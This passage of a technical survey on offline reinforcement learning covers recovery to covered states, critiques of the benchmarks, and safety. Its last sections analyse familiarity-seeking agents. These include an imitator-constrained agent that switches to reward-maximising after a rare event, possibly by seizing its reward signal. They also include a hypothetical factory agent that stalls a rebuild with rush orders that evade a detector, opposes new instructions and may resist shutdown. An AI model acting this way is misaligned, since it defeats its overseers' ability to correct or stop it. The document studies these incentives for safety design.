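|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 32.5% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 19.5% | 48.4% |
| Walker2d | 47.3% | 9.2% | 3.7% | 5.5% | 45.1% |
| Hopper | 51.0% | 20.9% | 6.2% | 6.7% | 58.7% |

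The supplement's comparison with RORL swaps the labels of the Hopper and Walker2d rows, as the undisturbed scores elsewhere in the paper show. The RORL column corrects this. The main results also misstate CQL's loss on Walker2d after five random steps. The score falls from 98.7 to 81.1, a loss of 17.8%, but the paper prints 47.3%, the figure for 20 steps.

OSR-v's performance on HalfCheetah fell by only 0.7% after 10 random steps but by 19.5% after 20, so a benchmark that stopped at 10 would not have shown this weakness.

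Some of CQL's loss may come from comparing different policies rather than from the disturbance. Jiang and colleagues took some of their undisturbed baseline scores from earlier papers, but had to run their own policies to get the disturbed scores. If their CQL policies were weaker than the published ones, the difference would look like a loss caused by the disturbance. Measuring from the five-step scores avoids this problem, and CQL still loses 25% on HalfCheetah and 36% on Walker2d between 5 and 20 steps, far more than OSR.

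The size of the push is unclear. Jiang and colleagues describe the random actions as Gaussian noise with a magnitude of 0.001, while the robots' actions range from −1 to 1. If they added this noise to the policy's actions, it is hard to see how it could halve CQL's Hopper score. If the random actions replaced the policy's, the robot was practically unpowered for up to 20 steps. Twenty steps last one second on HalfCheetah but 0.16 seconds on the other two robots, so the same level may displace the robots by very different amounts.

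The paper also includes image sequences of robots regaining their gait after a push. In some of them, the actions come from an inverse dynamics model that is given the matching state from an expert trajectory as its target. These sequences show that the model can guide a recovery, but a deployed policy would not have the expert trajectory.

Mao and colleagues added larger Gaussian noise, of magnitude 0.5, to the policy's actions for a varying number of steps. SCAS scored higher than TD3+BC, CQL and SDC for every number of steps tested, and its score fell less as the number grew.

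Noise applied while the policy runs tests resistance as well as recovery. In the running example, suppose the policy follows the logged rule everywhere and each action carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The next state is half the current state plus the noise. The state's standard deviation settles at 0.5/√(1 − 0.25), or about 0.58, so the state is inside the data about 92% of the time. Fifty noisy steps displace the state hardly more than five do. To test recovery alone, the tester would have to record the state when the noise stops and follow the run from there.

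Other robustness tests corrupt the policy's input without changing the robot's actual state. Jiang and colleagues attacked three robots with random errors, errors chosen to change the action most, and errors chosen to minimize the critic's value. A ten-critic version of OSR averaged 64.0 and RORL averaged 60.2. With larger training noise, the averages rose to 72.1 and 68.7. These scores are relevant to faulty sensors, but no attack directly moved a robot outside the states in its data.

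### Starting outside the data

A more direct approach starts the agent in unfamiliar states, as Zhang and colleagues did on their navigation map and Reichlin and colleagues did with a displaced gripper. Jiang and colleagues generated such starts for the locomotion robots with a generative adversarial network. One network generates states while a second tries to distinguish them from logged ones, and an added term is meant to favor states in which the behavior policy is most uncertain. (With a positive weight, the printed term would favor the opposite.) The results were:

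| Robot | CQL score | CQL recovery rate | OSR score | OSR recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20.4 | 33.8% | 40.1 | 69.9% |
| Hopper | 36.5 | 39.1% | 72.0 | 88.8% |
| Walker2d | 13.1 | 12.6% | 43.3 | 32.4% |

A tester needs recovery rates, and OSR's were at least double CQL's on every robot. But Jiang and colleagues do not define recovery or say how far the starting states were from the logged data. The second network also pushes generated states toward logged ones, so the data may already have covered some of the starting states. OSR scored slightly higher on Walker2d than on HalfCheetah, but its recovery rate on Walker2d was less than half as high, so the score would be a poor substitute for the recovery rate.

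Mao and colleagues ran a clearer test with a point robot on an open map from (0, 0) to (3, 5), with the goal at (2, 3). They deleted every transition that touched the rectangle from (0, 0) to (1.5, 2.5), a quarter of the map, and then started the robot at random positions inside it. Over five training seeds, with 1,000 test runs, SCAS left the rectangle after an average of 22.8 steps and IQL after 37.7. SCAS scored 571.9, with a spread of 2.7 between seeds, and IQL scored 335.0, with a spread of 114.9.

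In this test, the robot started far outside the data. A random point in the rectangle is on average 0.6 map units from the nearest edge with data beyond it. SCAS trains with noise of 0.003 standard deviations, so if the remaining log covers the map fairly evenly, the robot typically started more than a hundred times as far out as the noise would put it. SCAS therefore generalized well beyond the states it had trained on.

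The test does not show that SCAS's correction term made the robot leave the rectangle. The goal lies beyond the rectangle's upper right corner, so a policy that only heads for the goal would also leave. Moving the goal inside the rectangle, where the data were deleted, would separate the two explanations, since a policy that returns to its data would then move away from the reward. A comparison with SCAS trained without noise would also be useful. The time to leave measures only the first exit, and the robot could drift back in afterward.

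### The same method with different scores

Before comparing recovery results across papers, one should check whether the papers agree on undisturbed performance. For OSR and SDC, they often don't. Mao and colleagues reran OSR with its official code and reimplemented SDC:

| Method and dataset | Original score | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| OSR, Hopper medium-expert | 113.1 | 78.9 |
| OSR, Hopper medium-replay | 96.7 | 42.1 |
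| OSR, HalfCheetah medium-expert | 94.7 | 63.7 |
| OSR, AntMaze large-play | 37.9 | 0.0 |
| SDC, HalfCheetah medium-expert | 101.3 | 76.3 |
| SDC, Hopper medium-replay | 48.2 | 94.8 |
| SDC, Walker2d medium-replay | 30.3 | 78.5 |

SDC's locomotion total changed by only 11 points because large changes in both directions canceled out. OSR's score fell on all twelve locomotion datasets.

The AntMaze gap may come partly from different versions of the D4RL data, since Jiang and colleagues used version 0 and Mao and colleagues used version 2. Both papers list version 2 for locomotion, so the data version should not explain OSR's drop on Hopper. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. If the reported spread of 16.4 in the rerun is a standard deviation over five seeds, the gap of 34.2 points is more than four times the standard error.

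Tuning is a more plausible cause. Mao and colleagues tuned OSR for each dataset as its paper specifies, but the noise level that Jiang and colleagues recommend for Hopper, 0.005, is half the level that made training collapse in their sensitivity test. A small difference in how the two groups scaled the states could therefore have mattered. The larger spread in the rerun, 16.4 against 0.6, also suggests unstable training. Software may contribute too. Jiang and colleagues chose an unofficial implementation of CQL partly because the official code computes wrong gradients with an old version of PyTorch, the library it runs on. Identifying the cause would require changing one of these factors at a time.

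The gap between OSR's original and rerun scores is larger than the effect the disturbance test was meant to detect. After the strongest push on Hopper, OSR's original policies scored 106.1, 27 points more than the rerun policies scored without a push. OSR's robustness may therefore depend on training going as well as it did in the original runs. Mao and colleagues could have checked this by including OSR in their own disturbance test, but they did not.

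### Indirect measures

When a good expert is available, a tester can measure the error between the policy's actions and the expert's. Park and colleagues found that this error predicted return best when measured on states the policy itself visited. On states the expert visits, the error mostly measures imitation in familiar conditions, because the expert rarely strays far from its own path. To test recovery, a tester should query the expert at states away from that path.

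Even there, the size of the error does not determine whether the policy returns. In the running example, suppose the expert's action is −0.7. At state 2, any action below −0.4 moves the state toward the data, so the policy can be off by almost 0.3. At state 3.4, an error of 0.02 is enough to stop the state from moving back.

Whether a policy recovers can also depend on how long it takes to choose an action. Nguyen and Yoo (2025), in *One-Step Flow Q-Learning*, train a policy that generates an action in one step instead of a long series of denoising steps, and report its decision frequency alongside its D4RL score. A simulator normally waits for each action, so slow decisions don't reduce the score, but a real robot keeps moving while the policy computes. In the running example, the action −0.7 brings the state back from 3 in nine steps. If no action is applied for one step while the policy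 computes, the state reaches 3.6 and the same action can no longer bring it back.

### A minimal test plan

A practitioner with a simulator can start with a small version of the protocol:

1. Before training, hold out a tenth of the trajectories and use them to set the familiarity threshold.
2. Train the recovery method and a simple baseline with five seeds each. Cloning on noisy states is a good baseline because it achieved most of OSR's gain.
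3. Choose three displacements: one just past the threshold, one as large as the worst disturbance expected in use, and one twice that size.
4. Generate 100 shifted states at each size and run every policy from all of them. With two methods and five seeds, this takes 3,000 short runs.
5. Report the share that return, the median time, the largest deviation and the reward for each seed and size, along with scores from undisturbed runs of the same policies.
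6. Run the planner with true dynamics from the states where the policy failed, to find out which failures were avoidable.

The practitioner should decide in advance what share of runs must return to the data, and should keep some displacement directions out of any tuning. If all 100 runs at one displacement size return, the failure rate for that policy and that kind of displacement is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

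Without a simulator, the policy has to be tested on the real system. The practitioner should start with small displacements in directions where a failure does little damage, have someone ready to stop the system, and increase the size only after the policy has returned the system to the data in every run at the previous size. A few trials provide only weak evidence. Ten returns in ten trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26%.

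## Why covered states are not always safe states

A policy can pass every return test in the previous section and still cause harm, because those tests count a return to any covered state as a success. In the OSR paper, Jiang and colleagues twice write "in-sample(safe)", as if the two words meant the same, and they stress that an agent in healthcare must make decisions with safe consequences. They do not spell out why a covered state should be safe, but the argument is presumably this:

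1. The system was in every logged state and came to no harm.
2. A state in which the system came to no harm is safe for the learned policy too.
3. Moving from an unfamiliar state to a safe one is safe.

If all three statements were true, returning to the data would always be safe. Each of them can be false.

### Logs that contain harm

Some logs include many harmful states. Jiang and colleagues trained OSR on D4RL's random logs, among others. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Anqi Li and colleagues, reports that episodes in Hopper's random log last 22 steps on average, out of a possible 1,000. The simulator ends an episode early when the robot falls, tilts too far or moves a joint too fast. At 22 steps per episode, a million steps contain about 45,000 such failures.

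Jiang and colleagues also tested mixtures of up to 90% random and 10% expert data. For Hopper, the most random mixture would contain about 41,000 failures and only about 100 expert episodes. About 4% of the states in this mixture come one step before a failure, and the data covers them like any other states.

### Safe for someone else, or at another time

Whether a state is safe may depend on who or what is in control. In the running example, where the next state is 1.2s + a, suppose the hardware breaks beyond 4 and a skilled operator's log covers states up to 3. At 3, the operator applies −1.8, which brings the state to 1.8. A learned policy that starts at 3 and applies only −0.5 at each step will pass 4 after seven steps.

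Even a well-trained policy can't copy a decision that depended on something the log leaves out. Suppose a crane operator lowers loads over a walkway only after a colleague radios that nobody is on it. The log records the load's position but not the radio call, so it contains many examples of the load hanging harmlessly over the walkway. A policy that returns the load there may do so while people are underneath.

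A hazard can also appear after the training data is collected. If workers open a floor hatch in a hospital corridor, a delivery robot that measures only its own position and speed will still score the corridor as familiar. A robot with a camera may steer away, because the open hatch makes the image unfamiliar.

Even when nothing has changed, past survival is limited evidence of safety. For example, 30 crossings of a wet ramp without a slip do not rule out a 9% chance of slipping on each crossing.

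### The way back

A system can cause harm on its way back to the states its data covers. Suppose someone carries a sidewalk delivery robot across a busy street and puts it down in an empty parking lot. No logged trip went to the lot, and the nearest logged states are back across the street. The robot would be safer waiting in the lot for help, but neither SDC nor OSR has a term for hazards along the way.

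The table shows what a support-seeking policy, meaning one that tries to return to covered states, would do with this robot in four places:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Middle of the sidewalk: stays or returns, as intended | Edge of the curb, where the robot tipped over on several logged trips: stays or returns |
| Not covered | Empty parking lot: leaves, even if the way back crosses traffic | Roadway: leaves, as intended |

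### The case for treating covered states as safe

People who run expensive or dangerous equipment usually stop it before it does damage, so logs from ordinary operation contain few disasters. A place that looks safe to a person may be unsafe for a policy that has never trained there. For example, a robot in a parking lot that its training data doesn't cover is safe if it stops, but nobody knows what it will do if it keeps driving.

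The best evidence for the equation comes from an experiment with deliberately wrong rewards. Anqi Li and colleagues replaced the rewards in standard logs with zeros, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with the true rewards multiplied by −1. They then trained five ordinary offline methods on the altered logs, about 16,000 policies in all. These are the true normalized scores of ATAC, an actor-critic method that keeps its value estimates deliberately low, averaged over ten training runs:

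| Log | Logged behavior | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62.0 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper's medium log, policies trained with wrong rewards did better than those trained with the true reward. They also stayed upright for at least 997 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 457 for the logged behavior. Some manipulation tasks showed the same effect. In a peg-insertion task, ATAC succeeded 92% of the time with negated rewards, compared with 58% for plain cloning.

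These experiments did use the true reward to choose how pessimistic a method should be. For each log and each kind of reward, the researchers tried up to four levels of pessimism in the simulator and kept the one with the best true score.

### Why wrong rewards can work

Anqi Li and colleagues attribute the result to a "survival instinct", by which they mean that pessimistic training favors policies that stay within the data for a long time. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves this problem, whatever reward r̃ the log contains:

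maximize the expected return under r̃,

subject to never taking a pair (s, a) with d_D(s, a) = 0.

This can override a bad reward. Suppose every logged step has a reward of −1, the discount factor is 0.99, and a pessimistic method assigns a value of −200 to anything beyond the log. Staying upright forever is then worth −100. A fall that ends the log after 20 steps is worth about −182, with −18 from the steps and −164 from the unknown future. The policy therefore learns to stay upright even though every step has a negative reward.

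Staying in the data leads to good behavior only if the log has what Anqi Li and colleagues call a positive bias. A log has this bias if every policy that approximately solves the constrained problem, for any of the wrong rewards considered, earns a true return close to the best possible. The log must also cover what the optimal policy does. Hopper's medium log nearly has this bias because episodes end when the robot fails, so the longest ones are also the best. HalfCheetah's episodes last 1,000 steps however badly the robot runs, and the wrong rewards did much more damage there.

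On Hopper's medium-replay log, which contains many kinds of behavior, policies trained with wrong rewards learned to stay upright for about 900 steps but scored far lower than policies trained with the true reward. A wider log can therefore weaken the protection against wrong rewards, although Park and colleagues found that wider coverage generally improves policies trained with correct rewards.

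The bias can also favor unsafe behavior. If careful operators of a chemical plant stop a run at the first sign of a leak, while careless ones let it continue, the longest runs are the dangerous ones. Anqi Li and colleagues warn that when the bias conflicts with the user's intention, even the correct reward would not produce the right behavior.

### What the safety result assumes

If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, a sufficiently pessimistic method will visit only safe states with high probability. This theorem gives a reason to expect the policy to stay within its data, but it assumes that the data are safe.

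The Hopper and Walker2d experiments met the first condition because the researchers deleted the falls. D4RL ends an episode when the robot falls, which is equivalent to adding a state where the robot lies forever with no further penalty. Anqi Li and colleagues write that the agent "can stay within support by falling". In the calculation above, falling after 20 steps would then be worth −18, better than the −100 for staying upright.

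Deleting the falls also affected CQL, the method on which SDC and OSR are built. On Walker2d's medium log, CQL kept the robot upright for 991 steps with the original data but for only 87 to 322 steps with wrong rewards. It lasted 130 steps with the true reward and the falls deleted, so the wrong rewards may not be the cause. Whatever the cause, CQL's pessimism did not reliably keep the robot upright.

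Another test used 16 logs from a safety benchmark in which a simulated point robot or car incurs a cost for unsafe behavior. Anqi Li and colleagues deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC on the rest without any safety constraint. The resulting policies stayed within the cost limit on 9 of the 16 tasks. The best specialized safety method for each task, which had the full log and the costs, stayed within the limit on 7. This is good evidence for filtering a log, though the researchers used measured costs to choose the settings.

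On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, however, ATAC's costs were 2.8 to 6 times the limit. The specialized methods also struggled on these tasks, and Anqi Li and colleagues suggest that the logs are hard to learn from. Another possible reason is that deleting a harmful transition leaves the state before it in the log, even if harm is already unavoidable from that state. In the example with weak brakes, leaving the data was likewise unavoidable from 0.6.

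### Rewards that do not record harm

SCAS could avoid some unsafe covered states, since Mao and colleagues weight its recovery targets by value. But this works only if the reward reflects the harm. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort. A robot that slides along on its back gets the same reward as one that runs at the same speed with the same effort, so value weighting doesn't favor running. A harm that appears only after the log ends, such as a worn gearbox, doesn't affect the values either.

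### Recovering toward safe states

A more direct repair is to label the harmful states and train a policy to move away from them. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use a label c(s) that is 1 if the state violates a constraint, such as touching an obstacle, and 0 otherwise. A safety critic learns the discounted probability of a future violation:

Q_risk(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)].

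A task policy proposes an action, and the robot executes it if the critic's estimate of its risk, Q_risk, is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a recovery policy trained to minimize Q_risk chooses the action. Neither the threshold nor the recovery policy's goal depends on how familiar a state is. The recovery policy could therefore take the robot to a parking lot that isn't in the logged data if the critic correctly predicted a low risk there.

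The contrast with support-seeking is clearest in the training data. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected data by starting the agent in various places and directing it toward the nearest obstacle. A policy trained to return to the states in this data might well head for an obstacle, while the recovery policy learns from the same data to avoid obstacles.

Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the safety critic and the recovery policy on such data, then updated both as the robot learned its task online. They compared methods by the ratio of successes to violations over all of online training. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In three runs on a surgical research robot that had to reach a target without touching obstacles, its ratio was 3 times that of the next best method.

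These ratios do not show how well a recovery policy works without online learning. An ablation comes closer to showing this, on a simulated task of pulling a block out from among others without toppling any. Leaving out the offline training hurt performance far more than leaving out the online updates, and 1,000 offline transitions were enough for good performance.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had apparently detected the danger, but the recovery policy acted too late or chose poor actions. The discount factor affects how early the recovery policy takes over. If a collision is certain in k steps, the risk is γ_risk^k. With γ_risk = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, recovery begins 11 steps before the collision, which is too late for a vehicle that needs 15 steps to stop. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest the system could call a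 human supervisor at this point if recovery is hard to learn.

Later work changes both parts of the method. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026) predicts violations by simulating future states in a world model and compares this with Recovery RL's critic. *SEVI* (2026) trains its recovery policy offline, on 200 trajectories in which a person steered a real robot away from near-failure states. The reward depends only on predicted risk, so the policy aims for safe states rather than familiar ones, while an imitation term keeps its actions close to the demonstrated ones.

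When the recovery policy intervenes, Recovery RL records the outcome under the action the task policy proposed, so the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. This is sound for Recovery RL's own learning method, but it biases online methods that update a policy only from its own recent actions. *SafeExplorer* (2026) corrects this bias.

Safety labels cover only the harms that someone thought to define, and the safety critic, like any other network, has to extrapolate outside its data. Some latent-space filters therefore combine failure labels with a measure of uncertainty. The critic also needs examples of violations. *SafeExplorer* notes that offline training causes no new falls, but that collecting the dataset involved failures. Deliberately collecting harmful examples would be unethical in medicine, which Anqi Li and colleagues see as a reason to learn from data that contain only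 good behavior.

### What the collectors would have to document

Anqi Li and colleagues urge people who publish datasets to describe how they collected and cleaned them. For coverage to serve as a stand-in for safety, the description would have to include at least the following:

- What counted as harm, how the collectors checked for it, and how long they waited for delayed effects.
- Every early stop and human intervention, with the reason and how many steps before it remain in the log.
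- Which episodes or transitions they deleted, and whether they marked failures as ordinary endings.
- Who or what was in control, and what that operator knew that the log does not record.
- Where and when they collected the data, and what has changed since.
- Evidence that the system can remain safe from the covered states, such as long continuations or a calculation of its braking limits.

The record of interventions is especially important. Without it, nobody can tell whether a log ended because the shift was over or because someone pressed the emergency stop.

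## Familiarity-seeking as a source of caution in more capable agents

States covered by the training data can be dangerous, so designers of a delivery robot may do better to list the hazards it should avoid than to steer it back to those states. Nobody could write such a list for an agent that can send emails, hire people and write software, because the agent could cause kinds of harm nobody has thought of. Many of the worst outcomes, such as people permanently losing control of the agent, have no precedent. An agent that avoided everything unprecedented would avoid these outcomes without its designers having to name them.

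### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines such an agent mathematically. The agent starts with a countable set of world models that each predict observations and rewards from the whole history so far. It assigns each model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds β, a number below 1 that sets its degree of pessimism. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across these models.

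Suppose a routine action is worth 0.6 in every model, and a new action has these values:

| World model | Probability | Value of the new action |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.03 | 0 |

At β = 0.95, the agent keeps only A and B. The new action is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the agent takes it. At β = 0.98, the agent also keeps C, where the new action is worth nothing, so it chooses the routine action.

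Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the next action. It samples a world model and a mentor model from its beliefs and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It defers to the mentor if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

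The safety theorem concerns any event E that has not yet happened and that a program can recognize within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent ever takes an action that makes E happen for the first time, without the mentor choosing that action, is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E).

Here w(μ_E) is the prior probability of a model that matches the true world until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence from before E can rule this model out, because until then it predicts everything as well as the true one. If β is high enough for the agent to keep the model, every action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers to the mentor. This works even if nobody has described E or knows that it is possible.

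The bound requires extreme pessimism. If w(μ_E) is one in a million, limiting the risk to 1% means setting β to 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while at the start, which would make the true model more probable. Even so, the bound is informative only for events with w(μ_E) above 1 − β, and fewer than 1/(1 − β) world models can have a probability that high. The theorem also assumes that the true world is among the models and that real rewards are always above zero. The agent is intractable unless the set of models is very simple, so the argument is mathematical and the design is untested.

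The theorem applies equally to good and bad events, so the agent would be just as cautious about producing the first cure for a disease as about causing the first release of a pathogen. The theorem also doesn't cover what the agent does when someone else is about to cause E. In the altered copy, rewards stop no matter who caused the event. So if a routine action would prevent E, that action has a better worst case than letting E happen, and the agent has a reason to interfere.

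### Staying close to an imitator

A more practical way to keep an agent cautious is to penalize it for behaving differently from a trusted policy. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning with a penalty on the KL divergence from a base model trained to predict text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this constraint can fail in new situations because the base model only imitates the people the developers trust.

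Suppose those people never take a certain action, but the imitator takes it 1% of the time. The imitator's error is only about 0.01 by the measure that imitation training minimizes. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

The main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable policy and favors those with short programs. One such program imitates the people until some event E first happens, then pursues near-maximal reward. Before E, this program fits the data as well as one that imitates them throughout, so the imitator must give it a relative weight of at least 2^(−Δ), where Δ is the number of extra bits needed to write it. Those bits mainly describe the reward and the event. An agent can switch to this behavior after E with a one-time increase of about Δ bits in its divergence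 from the imitator, even if the people would never behave that way.

More training data hardly helps. It can raise Δ only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The result matters most if near-maximal reward is itself dangerous, for instance because the agent can get it only by seizing control of its own reward signal.

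They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The agent played a teacher talking with a student, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by another model. Mixtral was both the student and the base model. A hard cap limited the agent's total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over an episode of 256 tokens (word pieces). With 20 nats, an agent can take a course of action that the base model would take once in 485 million episodes.

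The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5. It used most of its allowed divergence from the unmodified model early on to establish a mutual silence, which then took almost no further divergence to continue. GPT-3.5, comparing pairs of transcripts, rated the unmodified model's teaching above that of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and above that of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. In longer episodes, the share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20.

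This result shows that an agent can use a small divergence allowance to lock in simple, bad behavior. It does not confirm the whole theorem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, and neither the base model nor the training was powerful enough to reproduce the predicted failure exactly. No unprecedented event in the conversations triggered the switch. The theorem also proves only that a high-reward policy exists within the limit, and a real training process might not find it.

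A tighter limit would prevent the switch but leave the agent little freedom. A limit of 10 nats spread evenly over a million actions allows a divergence of only 0.00001 nats per action. Cohen and colleagues instead propose a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator assigns 0.5 and 0.3 and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. As long as the set includes the correct model, an agent within the limit diverges from the people no more than it diverges from the imitator.

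The requests become rarer, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all time is finite. But a probability that falls as t^(−0.4) meets this condition and still produces about 400 requests in the first 10,000 steps. Nobody had a tractable version of this imitator when the paper appeared. The paper suggests that an ensemble might approximate one, but expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible.

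### Making the world familiar

So far, a preference for familiarity has limited what an agent does. The same preference can also motivate it to change its surroundings. An agent that dislikes unpredictable weather can stay indoors, but it can also build a shelter. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, use this example to introduce an agent whose only reward is

r = log p(s),

where p is a density model fitted to the states it has visited so far in the episode.

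Agents that plan further ahead have more reason to build a shelter. Suppose the reward is −3 per step outdoors, −10 per step during five steps of construction, and −1 per step in the finished shelter. Building gives a higher total reward only over at least 23 steps, so an agent that plans 10 steps ahead stays outdoors, while one that plans 100 steps ahead builds.

Berseth and colleagues observed such behavior in games and simulations. In Tetris, where falling blocks keep disturbing the board, the agent learned to clear rows and stopped losing, without any reward for playing well. In a maze with pursuing enemies, it accepted unfamiliar states at first to reach a room the enemies couldn't enter, although it needed an exploration bonus to discover this plan. In the shooting game Doom, it learned to avoid fireballs and shoot the enemies that threw them.

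The agent's surroundings can also include people's behavior. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) added the same surprise-minimizing reward to an agent for simulated energy pricing, and energy use became more regular than with the ordinary reward alone. Steadier use may be welcome in a power grid, but the agent is rewarded for making people more predictable.

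Berseth and colleagues suggest that minimizing surprise might counteract a badly specified reward by discouraging unusual behavior. They did not test this, and their results show that a familiarity reward can produce forceful action. They note that the agent may find trivial policies instead in static environments.

A similar puzzle arises for theories on which the brain works to minimize prediction error. In 2012, Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the "dark-room problem", the question of why people don't find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the usual answer, that surprise depends on what an organism expects. A person expects food and company, so a dark room would soon become surprising. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, add that minimizing prediction error over the long term favors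 exploration. Sun and Firestone (2020) object that people also ride rollercoasters and read poetry, which doesn't obviously reduce prediction error even in the long run.

Whether an artificial agent that seeks familiar states would stay in a dark room depends on whether its expectations change. SMiRL's density model adapts during the episode, so if the agent sits still for long enough, sitting still becomes familiar. A density model fitted once to logged data does not adapt. If machines were running in 95% of the logged hours, the agent's reward is log 0.95, or −0.05, when a machine is running and log 0.05, or −3.0, when it is idle. This agent would leave the dark room and try to restart the machines, even if someone had stopped them on purpose.

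### Interference incentives

Research on side effects offers a test for this problem. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) consider penalties that discourage an agent from changing its environment unnecessarily. A penalty can compare the current state with the starting state, but it then also penalizes changes that people make. In their example, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish toward a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the starting state is out of reach, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt first. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of this research, reports that agents did so under two of the three penalties tested with this comparison. The third penalty was always at its maximum, so interfering could not reduce it.

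*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines an interference incentive precisely. An added reward creates one if, with the task reward set to zero, some policy earns more than a chosen baseline policy, such as doing nothing.

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" adds a reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable. In the sushi environment, an agent trained with this reward interfered in every episode. The interference stopped once the reward no longer penalized the agent for losing tasks that would also have become impossible if it had done nothing. When a neural network estimated the reward, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The paper proves that the change removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic environments, but leaves random ones to future work.

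A fixed familiarity reward fails the same test whenever other people make the world less familiar and the agent can stop them. A similar correction would charge the agent only for unfamiliarity beyond what would have occurred without it:

max(0, u(s) − u(s′)),

where u is higher for less familiar states and s′ is the state that doing nothing would have produced. Estimating s′ requires a dynamics model, which is least reliable in unfamiliar states. The choice of s′ also matters. Krakovna and colleagues show that if s′ is the result of doing nothing since the start, an agent may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back to break.

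### The rebuilt factory

Suppose an agent learns to run a factory from three years of logs of people running it. It then assigns orders to machines, sends out carts and locks doors. The owners later decide to replace the old assembly line. The following is an argument about the agent's incentives, not a report of an experiment.

An agent whose reward includes a familiarity term may gain by delaying work that leads to unfamiliar states. Suppose this term is −1 per hour in the old factory and −4 per hour in the new one. The agent then gains 3 for every hour it delays the move, and it can cause delay by filling the old line with rush orders. Rush orders are common in the logs, so these actions would not look unusual to a detector. If engineers refit the density model after 100 hours in the new factory, the agent loses 300 in total instead of 3 per hour indefinitely, which weakens the incentive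 to delay but does not remove it. The agent also has a reason to work against new instructions that lead to unfamiliar states.

A one-off veto blocks an unfamiliar action when the agent proposes it but doesn't change the reward, so by itself it gives the agent no reason to preserve the old factory. An agent that plans ahead and can predict the vetoes does have a reason, because almost every action in the new factory would be unfamiliar and it could expect little reward there. Rush orders would still pass the veto. If the rebuild goes ahead anyway, the veto also blocks the agent from following instructions to use the new line, even though the agent isn't resisting the correction.

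If the agent asks for help, people can run the new line while it learns from what they do. Asking for help handles the rebuild best, provided that requests carry no penalty. If the designers penalize each request to limit their number, the agent can avoid penalties by keeping the factory as it was. Cohen and Hutter's agent has a related weakness even without a penalty. It calculates its worst-case value as if it would never receive help later, so it may judge the rebuild worthless but rush orders safe. It might then place the orders instead of asking.

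Whether an agent rewarded for familiarity resists shutdown depends partly on its training log. If people switched the system off every night and the log recorded the hours it was off, being off is familiar, and the reward gives the agent little reason to resist. A shutdown at noon, or a permanent one, could still be unfamiliar. But many systems stop recording when they stop running, so the log may contain no example of being off.

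| | Familiarity reward | One-off veto | Request for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | Rewards delay | Neutral, unless the agent plans around vetoes | Neutral, if asking is free |
| New instructions | Opposes unfamiliar ones | Blocks unfamiliar ones | People can demonstrate them |
| Shutdown in the log | Little reason to resist | Lets the agent switch itself off | Agent can comply without asking |
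| Shutdown not in the log | Can favor or oppose it | May stop the agent from switching itself off | Agent asks, and people can confirm |

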